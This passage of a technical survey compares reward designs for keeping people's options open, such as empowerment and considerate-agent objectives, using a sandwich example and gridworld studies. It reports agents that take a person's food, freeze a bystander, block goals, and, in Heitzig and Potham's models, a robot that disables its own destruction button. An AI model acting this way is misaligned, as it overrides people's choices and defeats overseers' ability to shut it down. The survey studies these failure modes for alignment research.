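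Rewarding a robot for keeping a person's options open works well with keys, but less well with a sandwich. Suppose the person could eat the sandwich, share it or save it for the evening, and the robot's job takes 30 steps. If the robot leaves the person alone, all three options are gone by the time it finishes. If it puts the sandwich on a high shelf at the start and hands it back at the end, all three remain and it gets the full reward. The reward therefore gives the robot a reason to stop the person from eating.

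The earlier example of a person burning papers shows the same difference. If the papers are the person's own diary, the person may want to burn them, in which case doing so raises their return. If the papers are somebody else's only manuscript, burning them lowers the owner's return. A reward for options treats both as losses. Both rewards favor stopping a person from drinking drain cleaner by mistake, since drinking it would reduce both their return and their options.

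The return also has a timing problem, because F covers only what happens after the agent finishes. Alamdari and colleagues avoid this problem through their assumption about when people act. If the robot's job takes 30 steps, a lunch eaten at step 20 adds nothing to F. If the robot holds the sandwich back until step 30 and the person eats it 20 steps later, lunch adds 0.82, so this robot too has a reason to delay lunch. Including what the person gains while the robot is working seems to be a simple fix. Discounted from the start, lunch is worth 0.82 at step 20 and only 0.61 at step 50, so the robot does better not to interfere. The same fix doesn't work for options, because the person uses them up by eating.

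The version without credit for improvements also has the drawbacks of a starting-state baseline. Alamdari and colleagues left other baselines to future work.

### Empowerment

Researchers often measure options by empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's next n actions and the state that follows them:

empowerment(s) = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(a₁…aₙ ; sₙ)

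Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing the actions would reveal about the later state. Empowerment is the maximum of this over all ways of choosing actions, so it doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about in n steps.

In the relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues argued that an agent maximizing its own empowerment would avoid irreversible side effects but also have an incentive to interfere. In the earlier room with 50 states, half of which include the sandwich, the robot's empowerment is 5.6 bits if it has time to bring about any of them. Once the person has eaten the sandwich, it drops to 4.6 bits, so the robot can keep the extra bit by taking the sandwich away first.

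Penalizing only a fall in empowerment below the baseline would remove that reason, but it would allow the swap of the sushi for a vase mentioned earlier without penalty. By default the vase stays whole and the robot can still choose whether to break it, which again gives 50 states. The swap also leaves 50, because the robot can still choose what to do with the sushi even though the vase is broken. Krakovna and colleagues did not see how to define an empowerment-based measure that avoids interference.

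If the robot instead maximizes the person's empowerment, it no longer gains by simply confiscating the sandwich, because the person would then have no control over it. But eating the sandwich also ends the person's control, so the robot does best if the person could eat it at any moment but never does. The robot might keep the person talking, or it might make a second sandwich, which the person would like much better.

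### Assistants that empower their users

An assistant rewarded for a person's empowerment doesn't need to know what the person wants. Early work on such assistants used simple game-like worlds. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that helps people write code.

Ellis and colleagues used a variant called effective empowerment, which depends on what people actually do rather than on the best way of choosing actions. A programmer writing routine code has little of it, because the next line is easy to predict. The assistant should therefore write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. To train it, they took programs that people had written, cut each at a random point, and used another language model to estimate how likely the continuation was. The assistant learned to produce the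 longest stretch of the continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to the baseline. It made 38% fewer suggestions than the baseline, and the programmers accepted them 31% more often. When a language model replaced the programmer, the assistant raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a baseline with ordinary fine-tuning.

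This is good evidence that an assistant can help without inferring goals, but weak evidence about interference, since the assistant could only suggest text and the programmer could always reject it. Effective empowerment also seems a poor measure of help when a person's behavior is predictable. If a person eats lunch at noon every day without fail, the choice carries no information, so the measure is 0 whether or not the robot lets the person eat.

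Empowering one person can also take influence from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* generated 400 small gridworlds and trained assistants with two different rewards, one for the user's empowerment and one for helping the user reach an inferred goal. The table shows how often a bystander ended up with less empowerment than they had around an assistant that acted at random:

| What the assistant can do | User's empowerment | User's inferred goal |
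|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that pursued an inferred goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby, perhaps because the bystander's movements got in the user's way. The assistant that maximized empowerment had less reason to do this, because it estimated empowerment as if the bystander moved at random. In another case, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stood on the bystander's goal and stayed there.

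These rates depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box where it is. This counts as a loss for the bystander because a random assistant sometimes moves the box. It would not count as a loss if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

### The person in the vat

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* combines a penalty for side effects with a simple model of other people's interests. Its gridworlds are based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step, and this reward does not depend on what happens to vats or people.

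The agent imagines N random reward functions and learns from its own experience how much of each it could get from any position. It then judges its actions from the other person's position:

R_emp = (1/N) · Σᵢ [Qᵢ(s_other, a) − Qᵢ(s_other, ∅)]

As in AUP, ∅ stands for doing nothing. A similar term penalizes actions that reduce what the agent itself could achieve. The agent can fall into a vat during training and get stuck, so it learns that being in a vat is bad for almost any goal.

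With both terms, the agent rescued the trapped person in at least 99.5% of late training episodes in each of the four rooms that had one. With only the side-effect penalty, it did so in at most 0.3%, because rescuing the person requires breaking a vat. With only the term for other people, it smashed nearly every vat in a simple room where nobody was trapped.

Random rewards measure what a person could do, so this method is closer to counting options than to estimating the person's return. It would pull somebody out of a bath they were enjoying because they could do more outside it. It also judges the other person's position by the agent's own abilities, the same assumption that led the agent to put the salt on the wrong shelf in the kitchen test. Its advantage over Alamdari and colleagues' method is that it works without anyone telling the agent what other people value.

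### Asking before obeying

A more detailed way to count people's options comes from Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They count the goals a person can reach, and reliable ones count for more. In the revised version, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power as

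I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ

where C_g(s) is the discounted probability that the person attains goal g, given how people and the robot actually behave. Their preferred value of ζ is 2. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. A person who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible results, has none.

Before lunch, the person with three uses for the sandwich has about 1.6 bits of power. Afterwards, the person has achieved only one of the three goals and has 0 bits. A robot that raises this kind of power therefore has a reason to slow the person down. But if it refuses outright, the person cannot attain the goal of eating, which also lowers their power.

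Heitzig and Potham work out this balance for a robot that can ask for confirmation before it carries out an order. Suppose the person presses the wrong button 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99. The discounted probability that the person gets what they wanted is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys.

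That is reasonable behavior, but the proof covers a robot that gives no weight to the person's later power. A robot that does give it weight has more reason to delay anything irreversible. Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to hand over the means of self-harm only if it believes the person most probably won't use them for self-harm. They also show that, in most cases they consider, the robot lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. Protecting people's options can therefore give a robot a reason to resist those same people. These results come from small mathematical models, which Heitzig and Potham left to later work to test in experiments.

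### Knowing people and choosing between them

The proposals differ in what the agent has to know:

| Proposal | What it counts | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|
| Alamdari and colleagues, main version | Return | What people value and how they usually behave |
| Alamdari and colleagues, options version | Options | What people may want to do and where they can start |
| Ellis and colleagues | Effective empowerment | How predictable the person's next words are |
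| *Considerate Self-imagination* | Options, judged by the agent's own experience | Where the other person is |
| Heitzig and Potham | Options, allowing for mistakes | How people would behave for each possible goal |

The return gives the best answer in the lunch example, but it needs the most information, and mistakes can do harm. If the robot wrongly believes that the person would rather save the sandwich for the evening, it will count taking the sandwich away as helping. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong distribution of value functions may lead to harmful behavior. Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing what anyone wants because, they argue, goals change and can't be reliably identified from behavior. But their method still needs a good model of how people act, and they warn that a convenient but inaccurate one could lead to wishful thinking.

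The agent must also choose between people whose interests conflict. Alamdari and colleagues let designers give each person a separate caring coefficient. In one test, the shortest path to an exit runs through Alice's garden, and she loses 20 whenever somebody walks on her flowers. An agent that gives Alice a weight of 0 walks through the garden, and one that gives her a weight of 1 goes around. At a weight of 10, the agent builds a fence, which forces Bob to take the long way too. It loses 50 by building the fence, but Bob's walk through the flowers would count as a loss of 200. The agent interferes with Bob for Alice's sake, even though it gives his interests the same weight as its own.

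Choosing these weights is difficult, partly because people's rewards may be on very different scales. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, suggest giving more weight to whoever can expect the least reward, or having the members of each group vote on a shared value function. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tried weighting the user's and the bystander's empowerment equally. In 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the assistant with equal weights raised it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward.

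Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids the problem of scale, because the probability of attaining a goal always lies between 0 and 1. They combine people's power as

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ·I_h)

where I_h is the power of person h and a higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least. At a ξ of 2, if one person loses their last choice between two things, no gain to three others who also had one such choice can make up for it. With four others, a large enough gain can.
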